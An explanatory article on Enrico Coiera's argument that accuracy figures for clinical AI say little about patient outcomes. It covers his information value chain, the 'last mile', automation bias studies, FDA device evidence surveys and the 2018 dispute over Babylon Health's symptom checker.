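# Enrico Coiera on evaluating clinical AI and the gap between accuracy and patient outcomes

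## Background: Coiera, his colleagues and how clinical AI is usually tested

Hospitals and clinics now use AI software to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness, suggest treatments and write up consultations. Developers mostly judge this software by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the right answer on cases where the answer is already known. Enrico Coiera, an Australian doctor and computer scientist, argues that accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether patients end up better off. He develops this argument through an "information value chain", which runs from the use of a system to a changed patient outcome. He calls the stage at which people fit an algorithm into real care the "last mile".

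Coiera studied medicine at the University of Sydney. He then enrolled at the University of New South Wales for a master's in biomedical engineering, since he could find no one willing to teach computing to a doctor, as he recalls in Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025). He finished a computer science PhD on AI in 1990, ran clinical computing at a Sydney hospital, and spent about ten years at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories in Bristol, where he looked for ways to add AI to patient monitors. His textbook was first published in 1997 and is now in its third edition as *Guide to Health Informatics* (health informatics is the study of how health services create, share and use information). Back in Australia, he founded the Centre for Health Informatics, which moved to Macquarie University in Sydney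 in 2014. He still directs it, according to his byline on Coiera (2026), *Don't walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare*, and he leads the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare, which he founded. The Alliance began in 2018 and its members include over 100 organisations and other partners, according to Magrabi (2025), *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

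### An older complaint about evidence

Coiera's concern with evidence predates the current wave of AI. His 2016 blog post *Evidence-based health informatics* is about electronic health records and large government IT projects, and does not discuss AI. He describes people in the field as living in two universes, one full of gadgets and promises, the other full of clinicians fighting with slow systems that do not fit their work. He blames the gap on a habit of starting with the technology. His colleague Branko Cesnik once sat through a long presentation on the architecture of a proposed national system, then objected that the speakers had broken the first law of informatics, which is that a clinical system exists to solve a clinical problem.

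Coiera took his proposed remedy from evidence-based medicine, which pushed doctors to base their decisions more on research and data than on personal experience. He remembered doctors strongly resisting it in the late 1990s, arguing that the trials did not apply because every patient was different. He heard the same excuse from people building hospital software. He wanted anyone choosing, designing or installing a system to be able to look up the answers to ordinary questions, such as how many drugs a drop-down menu can safely show or whether an electronic record reduces the time doctors spend on documentation.

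He did not expect randomised trials to supply most of those answers. Health IT projects are, in his words, "complex interventions in complex systems", so a result from one hospital may need adjusting before another can use it. He thought researchers would need case libraries and historical data as well as trials, and he expected the change to take decades. This early position applied to all health software.

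### Who wrote what in 2019

*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Support* (Magrabi, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2019) is a position paper on how to evaluate AI at each stage from design to routine use. It appeared in the 2019 *Yearbook of Medical Informatics*, which the International Medical Informatics Association (IMIA) publishes, and is easy to confuse with another piece in the same yearbook. Coiera is not one of its eleven authors, who wrote on behalf of two working groups, one from IMIA and one from its European counterpart.

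*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Support* is easy to mistake for Coiera's work. Farah Magrabi, the first author, is a professor at the same Macquarie institute as Coiera and has published with him for years. The paper cites several works by Coiera, the oldest from 1996, including some he wrote with Magrabi. Elske Ammenwerth, the second author, had also written on the subject before, including a 2005 article with Nicola Shaw, "Bad health informatics can kill". Most of the same group returned to the theme four years later, again without Coiera, in *The need to strengthen the evaluation...* (Cresswell, Rigby and colleagues, 2023), an article on AI-based decision support in the journal *Health Policy*. Coiera and this group agree on a great deal, but the position paper's recommendations are Magrabi, Ammenwerth and their co-authors' own.

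Coiera contributed a keynote, "The Price of Artificial Intelligence", to the 2019 volume. He thought human-level general AI was nowhere in sight, but that this hardly mattered because the narrow systems already available could change much of healthcare if people applied them carefully. He expected a steady and growing flow of applications over the following decade, many niche at first and mainstream later, and a transformation within about twenty years.

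The "price" in the title is what health services would have to give up or rebuild to adopt AI. AI scribes (software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note) would save typing, but doctors would have to check and edit the notes, and some would stop checking. Image-reading systems tend to do best on data that resemble their training data, so hospitals hoping for a cheap product that works anywhere might have to pay for expensive local retraining. Cheap machine reading would also disrupt payment in the many countries that pay radiologists by the image. In primary care, Coiera worried that AI-based services would attract young and healthy patients and leave older, sicker ones to a poorer conventional system. He praised radiologists for engaging with AI early, and concluded that the greatest loss would come from refusing to engage.

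Parts of the keynote quickly became outdated. Coiera wrote in 2019 that the technology to turn a conversation between several speakers into an accurate clinical summary did not yet exist. In *Don't Walk. Run. AI in healthcare*, a policy roadmap for Australia, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) list scribes built on large language models among the current uses of AI. Their 28 recommendations include faster adoption and immediate funding of post-market surveillance to detect new risks in systems already in routine use.

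The roadmap says that decision support, including diagnosis, image screening and the choice of therapy, has "a strong evidence base", which may surprise readers who know Coiera as a critic. This most likely refers to older systems, since the next sentence treats newer data-driven approaches as an area of active innovation. A broader claim would be hard to reconcile with the figures for recently authorised products, given below.

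### What the accuracy figures mean

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals assessments or recommendations about a particular patient. This definition follows *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ji, Genchev and colleagues, 2021). A typical system produces a probability, such as a 14% chance that a tumour is malignant. To turn that into advice, somebody has to choose the probability above which the system raises an alarm.

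Once a threshold is set, sensitivity and specificity describe how well the alarms work. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, using a system with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

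| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system finds 90 of the 100 ill people, but it also raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, which gives a positive predictive value of about 8%. A doctor working with the system would see roughly eleven false alarms for every true one, and might understandably start to ignore them. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, about 69% of the same system's alarms would be right, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because in the first group a program that declared everybody healthy would be right 99% of the time without finding any of the ill people.

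The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

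AUC depends only on the ranking, though, and a patient deciding about surgery needs to know whether the probability itself is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the patients it puts at 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues divide every ADNEX probability by 100 to show that a model with a high AUC can be badly calibrated. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.91, but a woman at 80% risk now gets a score of 0.8% and is advised against the operation she needs.

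Good results on both would still not show whether a model should be used. Van Calster and colleagues say that no value of AUC makes a model "useful", because AUC leaves out the consequences of mistakes. They account for these by asking how many false alarms a clinician would accept for each true one. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women with benign tumours will have the more extensive operation for each woman with a malignant one.

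Among the 10,000 people above, the system raises eleven false alarms for each true one. That is more than the nine that the exchange rate allows, so if each alarm led to something as serious as that surgery, the clinic would do better to ignore every alarm. If an alarm led only to a blood test, and doctors would accept nineteen needless tests to find one ill person, the same system would be worth having. Coiera's objection begins with two assumptions behind this calculation, that clinicians do what the alarm suggests and that the treatment then works as expected.

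### Accuracy, process and outcome

Besides accuracy, an evaluation can measure the process of care and patient outcomes. A process measure describes how staff deliver care, such as the time they spend on notes or the number of tests they order. A patient outcome is what happens to the patient. For a system that spots blocked arteries on brain scans after a stroke, sensitivity is an accuracy metric, the minutes between scan and treatment are a process measure, and whether the patient can walk three months later is an outcome. Better sensitivity may well lead to faster treatment and better recovery, but evaluators have to check whether it does.

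Few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes, at least in public. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI-enabled device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of those trials, a process measure in three, and something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, in the other three. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

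The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registrations from links in the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss a trial that a manufacturer began after authorisation or left out of its summary. But even if there were several times as many trials, the great majority of devices would still not have one. Most of these devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company that can sell its product this way has little commercial reason to pay for a large trial.

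An earlier survey by Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reached a similar result. Among 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, the official summaries mentioned a randomised trial for six and patient outcomes for three. Both teams relied heavily on FDA documents, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy figures were often missing, with only 24% of summaries giving a sensitivity, 22% a specificity and 6% an AUC. A hospital that wanted to repeat the 10,000-person calculation for a product it was about to buy would usually not find the inputs in these summaries.

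Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked a looser question, whether a device had any study of its performance in a clinical setting. Of 903 devices, 505 had one, 218 had none, and it was unclear from the documents whether the other 180 did. Manufacturers later recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study and 7.8% of those without. The difference is suggestive, but it rests on 30 recalls, and products that combine software with hardware were much more likely to be recalled regardless of their evidence.

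Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and many scribes, shows a similar pattern. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a 2026 article, cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies that tested such models on healthcare tasks. About 95% of the studies measured accuracy, about 1% measured calibration, and only 5% used data from the care of real patients. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, found a higher share using real patient data in eye medicine, at 45 of 187 studies. Half of the 187 used only virtual patients or questions not based on a patient case.

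## Why an accurate system may not help patients

In the earlier example, a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of them are ill, and the system finds 90 of those. Suppose doctors follow up 60% of the correct alarms, 80% of the patients they follow up get the right treatment, and the treatment helps half of those who get it. About 22 people end up better off. If the developers raise the system's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, the number rises to about 23. If the clinic instead keeps the same software and gets doctors to follow up 80% of the correct alarms, the number rises to about 29.

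These percentages are only for illustration, and the calculation leaves out any harm from the 990 false alarms, but it illustrates Coiera's argument. A correct answer improves a patient's health only if several later steps also go right. Accuracy is often not what most needs work, and if any later step fails completely, more accuracy doesn't help the patient.

### Five steps from the screen to the patient

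*Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) divides the route from using a system to affecting a patient's outcome into five steps. Its example is a clinician reading an electronic health record.

1. Interaction: the clinician opens the record and looks through the patient's laboratory results.
2. Information received: one result is news to the clinician, and the others add nothing.
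3. Decision changed: the clinician decides that the patient should be on a different drug.
4. Care process altered: the patient stops the old drug and starts the new one.
5. Outcome changed: the patient does better, or worse, than on the old drug.

The chain can stop at any step, and it usually stops before the patient's outcome changes. Clinicians read records far more often than they change their minds, and many changes of treatment make no difference to the patient. Events further down the chain are therefore rarer, but each one usually matters more. Preventing an injury from a drug is worth more than preventing an unsafe prescription, which is worth more than making an alert easier to read. Coiera allows exceptions, such as a service so short of staff that saving a few minutes at the first step is worth a great deal.

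Accuracy metrics mostly belong to the second step, since they describe the quality of the information a user receives. High accuracy there does not imply good results at the third, fourth or fifth step, and neither does high usage at the first. Coiera imagines a government that builds a summary health record for every citizen and declares success because millions of records exist and updates arrive every month. Those figures don't measure whether clinicians look at the records or whether patients benefit. The government can easily count uploads but may find it very hard to measure patient benefit, which helps explain why some figures get published and others don't.

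### Putting a value on information

Coiera borrows two formulas from decision theory. The first needs a utility, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a patient prefers an outcome. Since outcomes are uncertain, he multiplies the utility by the chance of getting it:

expected utility = probability × utility

The value of information is then the difference between two courses of action:

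value of information = expected utility of option 1 − expected utility of option 2

In his example, a genetic test result would help a clinician choose between two drugs. The clinician has a 0.4 chance of finding the result in the record, and finding it has a utility of 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. There is a 0.6 chance of not finding it, and prescribing without it has a utility of only 0.1, because the drug may well not work. That gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The value of the information is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30. (The published chapter misprints the 0.06 as 0.6 in this last line, which would make the answer negative.)

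The example has a more serious problem than the misprint. It subtracts the value of not finding the result (0.06) from the value of finding it (0.36) to get 0.30, but both are possible outcomes of looking, and the clinician can only choose whether to look. Looking is worth 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 and not looking is worth 0.1, so the difference is 0.32. The two answers happen to be close here, but they can have opposite signs when the result is hard to find. With a 5% chance of finding it, Coiera's subtraction gives −0.05, as if looking did harm, whereas comparing looking with not looking gives +0.04. The general formula is sound, but it has to compare two options that the clinician can choose between.

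Under the formula, information that changes no decision has a value of zero, however accurate it is. If getting that information harms the patient, as a risky biopsy might, its value is negative.

### A chain that broke at the fourth step

Coiera applies the method to an "audit and feedback" tool, which sends clinical teams regular reports on how well they are doing. The tool was a Dutch web-based system, not AI. It scored cardiac rehabilitation centres on quality indicators, compared them with their peers, and marked each score with a traffic-light colour. Teams then chose indicators to work on and drew up action plans.

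| Step | Events | Probability | Utility | Path expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1,000 indicators accessed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Information received | 614 flagged as poor | 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Decision changed | 379 chosen for action | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Care process altered | 31 acted on | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.028 |
| Outcome changed | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Each probability is the share of events from the previous step that continue to the current one. The path expected utility of a step is its utility multiplied by all the probabilities up to that point. For the fourth step, this is 0.92 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.62 × 0.08, or about 0.028. The value falls most sharply between making a decision and acting on it. Coiera concludes that the problem lay in the setting, where teams needed resources and leadership, and that a better tool would not have changed the outcome.

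*Optimizing Digital Health Informatics* (Gude, van der Veer and colleagues, 2016), which Coiera co-wrote, reports the counts of 614, 379 and 31 from the Dutch centres. It gives no figure of 1,000 and no utilities, and it describes calculating expected utility as a next step, so the starting total and the whole utility column are best read as illustrative. The utilities only range from 0.8 to 0.95, so nearly all of the fall comes from the event counts, and the table would show the same weak step without any utilities.

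The counts also have problems. Gude and colleagues describe the 614 as indicators below the benchmark, but the abstract of the underlying field study, *How does audit and feedback influence intentions of health professionals* (2016), gives 614 as the total number of indicator observations analysed. Teams left about half of the below-benchmark indicators alone and chose others that already scored well, so the 379 cannot simply be a subset of 614 poor scores. Teams also often chose the same indicator again in the next round because they had not finished working on it, which would inflate the 379.

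Gude, van Engen-Verheul and colleagues (2016) report the randomised trial of the tool in *Effect of a web-based audit and feedback intervention with outreach visits*. Teams achieved 49 of their 233 improvement goals, or 21%, compared with 8% in Coiera's table. The trial covered 18 centres and 14,847 patients. Some centres received feedback on psychosocial care and others on physical rehabilitation, so each group served as the other's control. The researchers found no effect on any of 11 care processes or six patient outcomes, although they could not rule out that the trial was too small to detect one. The zero in the last row of Coiera's table represents this overall result; nobody traced the 31 completed actions to individual patients.

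The trial mostly supports Coiera's explanation of why the teams stalled. Insurers capped budgets, managers from different disciplines had competing interests, and the cardiologists and managers who could have pushed changes through often missed the meetings. But teams also ignored the benchmarks in 48% of their selections in the field study, and some professionals disagreed with the benchmarks or did not think an indicator measured anything essential. Those objections are partly about the information itself, so a better tool might have helped a little, though probably not enough to make up for the missing managers.

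### The last mile

In *The Last Mile*, a short commentary without new data, Coiera (2019) argues that these problems are the developer's too, even when the software did its job. He divides the making of a machine learning system into three "miles". In the first mile, developers gather, label and clean the data. In the middle mile, they build algorithms and test how well these perform on the data. The last mile is connecting an algorithm to real care and testing whether it changes anything. Most published research stops before the last mile, and Coiera thinks more of it should cover that stage.

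Coiera uses the example of thyroid cancer. Researchers had shown that machine learning could detect cancer on thyroid scans at least as well as human experts, which he accepts as a technical feat. But doctors already overdiagnose thyroid cancer, finding tumours that would never have caused trouble, and then overtreat it. More detection could send more people to surgery they do not need. In terms of the value chain, the system would improve the information, change decisions and alter care, but patients' outcomes could still stay the same or get worse. Coiera thinks these patients need less aggressive management more than they need better diagnosis.

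The thyroid example works best as an argument against systems that find more cancers. A system that was better at recognising harmless lumps might spare people biopsies and operations, so the example does not show that accuracy is useless in an overdiagnosed disease. The benefit depends on which errors the system removes and what doctors would have done about them, and a single accuracy score doesn't show either.

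Coiera groups the difficulties of the last mile under measurement, generalisation and calibration, and local context. The measurement problem is the gap between accuracy and outcomes already described. He adds that AUC averages over every possible threshold, while a clinic may use only a narrow range.

As in his keynote, Coiera warns that a system may generalise poorly, doing worse on patients unlike those in its training data. Even in one hospital, the patient population changes with the seasons, migration or an outbreak. Someone has to notice the change and recalibrate the system, perhaps repeatedly, because the accuracy measured before launch does not hold indefinitely.

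A predictor that improves care can look as if it is getting worse, a point Coiera takes from work by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating within a day, so 40 of them would deteriorate without intervention. Nurses respond to the warnings and prevent 30 of these cases. The records now show only 10 deteriorations, and the model seems to overstate the risk fourfold. If engineers retrain it on those records, the new version will give similar patients a 10% risk, the warnings may stop, and the deteriorations will come back. Anyone looking only at predictions and outcomes would struggle to tell this success from a real failure, because they would not know what the nurses did.

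Local context also affects whether an accurate system helps patients. Coiera describes an organisation as a network of people, processes and technologies, and implementation as fitting something new into that network. No two networks are the same, so the same software can work in one hospital and fail in another with similar patients. The network also keeps changing, partly because of the software itself. Coiera recommends that developers stop treating the three miles as a sequence and instead build and test in small rounds, close to where clinicians will use the product.

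This advice is sensible but expensive to follow. A system designed for one hospital may suit the next one badly, and few hospitals can afford to build their own. Coiera recognises that developers must balance reusing general technology with meeting local needs, but he does not say where the right balance lies.

### When people stop checking

In the opening example, doctors ignore some correct alarms, but they can also follow wrong ones. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice and stop checking it. Coiera's group has studied this bias in the laboratory.

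*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, with Coiera as last author) describes a study of 120 students in the final two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario contained one medicine that the patient should not have had. One of the errors was potentially lethal, five were serious and three were significant.

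In a third of the scenarios, the system gave correct alerts. In another third, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

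| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Refused a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without help, the students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions. With correct alerts, they missed very few. When the system failed to warn them of the danger, they missed far more than they did without the system. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced total prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Interruptions and more complicated scenarios made no clear difference to the bias.

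Counting events along the value chain can also mislead. The false alarms changed a great many decisions, which would look like success at the third step if no one checked whether the changes were good.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, measured how often and for how long the students used the drug reference. In scenarios where they opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Students who read less made more errors. But 46% of participants with incorrect alerts missed the error even though they had opened the page that would have revealed it, compared with 35% without alerts. Mental overload does not seem to explain this, since another analysis by the same team found that students who missed errors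 had been under less mental load than those who caught them.

If these error rates held, an accurate system would still have helped these students a great deal. A system that was right in nine scenarios out of ten would leave about 15% of dangerous prescriptions undetected, compared with 49% for students on their own. To match students working alone, it would need to be right in about 41% of scenarios if only missed dangers count, or about 67% if refusing a safe medicine counts as an equally bad error. But the error rates probably would not hold. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less well when it was more reliable, so users of a better system may be less able to catch its remaining failures. The gain from accuracy would then be real but smaller than the accuracy figures suggest.

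The participants were also students working on imaginary patients, and the alerts were wrong half the time. Evidence suggests that experienced doctors do better, but wrong advice still often misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. That system was also simulated. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real patients whose heart tracings a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of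 cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

These results complicate Coiera's hope that humans and computers will do some tasks best together. *A New Informatics Geography* (2016) separates these shared tasks from those that suit humans, computers or neither. Prescribing looks like a shared task, but in the experiment, students with the computer's help did better than students alone only when the computer was right.

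### Limits of the value chain

Coiera writes that his theory's strongest assumption is that technology exists to improve specific decisions, and that those decisions could have a detectable effect in the world. This assumption suits an alert about a dangerous drug, but it suits an AI scribe less well because a scribe mainly saves typing and may not affect any particular decision.

Coiera argues that a value chain can end at any step. Every step can have its own value, unlike in an ordinary decision tree, where only the final outcome has one. A hospital could therefore judge an AI scribe by the time it saves. But a vendor can also stop at whichever step looks best. Coiera warns against choosing process measures that give a false sense of success, and also against demanding clinical outcomes from a tool whose benefit comes earlier in the chain. Both warnings are fair, but the theory has no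 rule for deciding which one applies, so evaluators would have to settle what a tool is for before they see the results.

Earlier steps influence later ones, but Coiera says that nobody knows the function relating the utility of one step to the utility of another, because different patients, users and outside events come in at each step. He therefore measures utility separately at every step. This is his complaint about accuracy in formal terms. If hospitals knew the function, a good enough AUC would be all the evidence they needed. Without it, the chain is better for locating a failure than for predicting or explaining one. In the Dutch example, the counts showed where the improvement plans stalled, but explaining why took other research.

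The most important exception concerns tools that replace a service that already works. Suppose a general practice moves some appointments to video. Patients like and use the service, but their survival and quality of life do not change. Coiera would not call this a failure. If face-to-face care was already good and the aim was to save patients a journey, the video service only has to cut in-person visits at a reasonable cost without making outcomes worse. Someone still has to check that outcomes have not worsened.

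This exception could apply to many AI products, including scribes and systems that read scans as well as a radiologist but faster. Whether it does depends on where the product is used. In a city hospital with plenty of radiologists, an AI reader replaces an adequate service, so "no worse" is a reasonable standard. In a remote clinic where nobody reads the scans, the same product adds a service that was missing, and it would be fair to expect patients to do better.

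## Testing in stages, before and after deployment

The fullest account from Coiera's circle of what to test and when is *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Support*, the 2019 position paper by Magrabi's group. The group recommend evaluation during design and development, at selection, in use, and for as long as the system runs. Their paper combines a narrative review with expert opinion and includes no systematic search or new data. They call for measuring effects on patients but do not prescribe randomised trials, and they let the choice of method depend on the question the evaluators want to answer.

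### From design to routine use

During design and development, evaluators test how well the algorithm performs on data. The right measure depends on what the software is for. Triage software needs good discrimination, meaning that it separates urgent patients from the rest. Software that predicts a patient's risk of dying, to inform a shared decision about treatment, needs accurate estimates for every type of patient. The typical failure is the poor generalisation that Coiera warned about, which can happen just because another clinic captures images differently.

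An accurate program can also be ethically flawed. For example, a program that ranks patients for a donated organ might include expected lifespan, which puts people at a disadvantage if poverty has shortened their life expectancy. Accuracy metrics would not reveal this problem, because the lifespan predictions may be correct.

When choosing a product, a hospital asks whether the data behind it resemble the hospital's own patients and routines. Magrabi's group give the example of an algorithm that links blood pressure to complications in intensive care, where monitors measure pressure continuously. The algorithm may fail on a ward where staff measure pressure once a day. The underlying records may also be unreliable, for instance because staff found ways around compulsory fields.

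The group propose labels to help buyers, which would describe the training population (including its demography and treatment setting), the decisions the system supports, the clinical environment and any known problems. They think a standard set of population characteristics could be verified without exposing a company's technical design. The label would let a hospital rule out obviously unsuitable products, but a product with a suitable label could still fail there. They leave the details of the label for later work.

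Once clinicians use the system, evaluators compare their decisions with and without it to see whether its advice changes them. They also ask whether the advice fits the workflow and reflects current knowledge. At this stage, the group worries most about automation bias. They expect it to be worse with machine learning than with simple rules because users cannot easily check the reasoning. This was a prediction, since the prescribing experiments they cite used rule-based alerts. To reduce the bias, they suggest more interpretable models, explanations of how a system reached its conclusion, and training in vigilance.

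Surveillance continues after deployment because conditions change and some algorithms update themselves. The typical failure is an unnoticed error, such as a wrong setting that takes months to discover.

### Choosing what to monitor

For continued monitoring, Magrabi's group adapts a four-step method from a Nordic project on digital health indicators. For example, a hospital using software that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would first define the context: the software's components, outputs and risks, the wards it covers and the people it affects. It would then set monitoring goals, such as fewer late treatments. Next, it would decide how to find and group indicators, perhaps using published research or expert advice. Finally, it would specify the data for repeated measurement and for feedback from different users.

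The group sort possible indicators into six categories, which they take from a general model of information system success by DeLone and McLean.

| Category | Examples of what to monitor |
|---|---|
| System quality | Reliability, response time, integration with other software |
| Information quality | Quality of the input data, sensitivity, specificity, types of error |
| Service quality | Help for users, long-term use of their feedback |
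| Use | How often staff use the output |
| User satisfaction | Acceptance, trust, ability to spot false results |
| Outcomes | Appropriate decisions, efficient care, patient outcomes, safety incidents, fairness |

Accuracy metrics fill only part of one row. But the method sets no minimum for any category, so a hospital could monitor response times and staff satisfaction thoroughly while barely monitoring patient outcomes. The group also suggests the European CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, as a possible proxy for patient safety. That seems a weak proxy for surveillance, because a mark obtained before sale provides little information about later changes in performance.

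### The Babylon case

In June 2018, Babylon Health, a London company, announced that its symptom checker could diagnose common diseases as well as doctors could. The checker, a chatbot, asked people about their symptoms, listed possible causes and advised them where to seek care. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reported the company's evidence.

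Independent clinicians wrote 100 case descriptions, each based on a condition the chatbot covered. General practitioners, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients and consulted both the chatbot and seven hired doctors, who each saw between 47 and 78 cases. In the table below, recall is the share of cases in which the list of possible conditions included the right one. Precision is the share of listed conditions that were right, and F1 combines the two.

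| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| Average of all seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Average without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |

An independent judge also set a range of acceptable triage advice for each case. Babylon's advice was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum in 97.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the human doctors. It fell within the acceptable range in 90.0% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the human doctors. Three of Babylon's own doctors repeated the exercise, and one put Babylon's advice within range in 74.0% of cases, compared with 83.5% for the human doctors.

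Two days after the announcement, Coiera (2018) reviewed the study in *Paper Review*. He welcomed the company's decision to publish, but objected that the study had no real patients, few independent assessors and no statistical tests. He also noted that without Doctor B, who did much worse than the others, the doctors beat Babylon on every measure. The last row shows that this is correct, although their lead in precision is only 0.3 percentage points. Babylon later replied, also correctly, that its system still performed much like Doctors A and D. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Babylon's recall is roughly 71% to 87%, so the study was too small to establish a winner.

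Some of Coiera's other objections were weaker. He thought the case numbers made no sense and worried that only Babylon had seen the easy cases. But the doctors' consultations add up to 396, or about four doctors per case, which fits the published design. He also likened the study to testing an algorithm on its own training data, but Razzaki and colleagues kept their test cases separate. The test cases did involve conditions that the system covered, which favoured Babylon, since real patients also have conditions it does not cover.

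Management in Practice reported that Babylon had also publicised a score of 81% on questions from the British general practice exam, compared with an average of 72% for real candidates. According to Coiera, Babylon got credit if the right answer was among its first three suggestions, and it scored 75% on 36 questions from one part of the exam and 87% on 15 from another. The simple average of those scores is 81%. He suspected that human candidates had to name a single diagnosis, which would make the comparison unfair.

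Fraser, Coiera and Wong published the criticism in *The Lancet* in November 2018, in a letter titled *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They acknowledged that Babylon's system might improve on the average symptom checker, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). But they found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and warned of "a possibility that it might perform significantly worse". They pointed out that doctors, not lay users, had entered the data. According to Telecare Aware's *Is Babylon Health’s AI on par with a human diagnostician?*, they also wanted regulation to be based on evaluation guidelines.

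Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that the company had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings and had itself called for larger real-world studies. The journal version of the study, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), cites the *Lancet* letter for the order such studies could follow. Early observational studies come first, then randomised controlled trials, then post-market surveillance during routine use, with exposure to real clinical settings increasing at each step. This is more specific than the IMIA paper, which has stages but does not require a trial.

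Baker and colleagues also defend written cases. Rare diseases seldom turn up in an ordinary clinic, so testing a system on them with real patients would take a very large trial. That is a good reason to begin with invented cases, but Babylon's checker was already in wide use. By December 2019 people had used it more than 1.7 million times, and no peer-reviewed randomised trial of it existed, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper, told Undark that she would never introduce such a system into practice based on that study alone.

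Fraser himself later took the observational step. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022) tested a checker with patients in an emergency department. The guidelines have come more slowly. Kopka and Feufel wrote in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) that the field still lacked a high-quality standard framework, and they proposed one.

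### Why one good study is not enough

Even a well-run trial of Babylon would not have shown whether the result held elsewhere. Coiera, Ammenwerth and colleagues argue in *Does health informatics have a replication crisis?* (2018) that researchers in their field rarely repeat one another's experiments, and often change too much when they do.

Their main example is a 2005 study by Han and colleagues, who found that more patients died after a hospital introduced computerised order entry, the software that doctors use to order drugs and tests. The finding alarmed other researchers, who ran follow-up studies in different hospitals, with different software or equipment, and tried to fix the mistakes they saw in the original introduction. Nobody repeated the study under the original conditions. If deaths did not rise elsewhere, the original result may have been wrong, or the later hospitals may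 have managed the introduction better.

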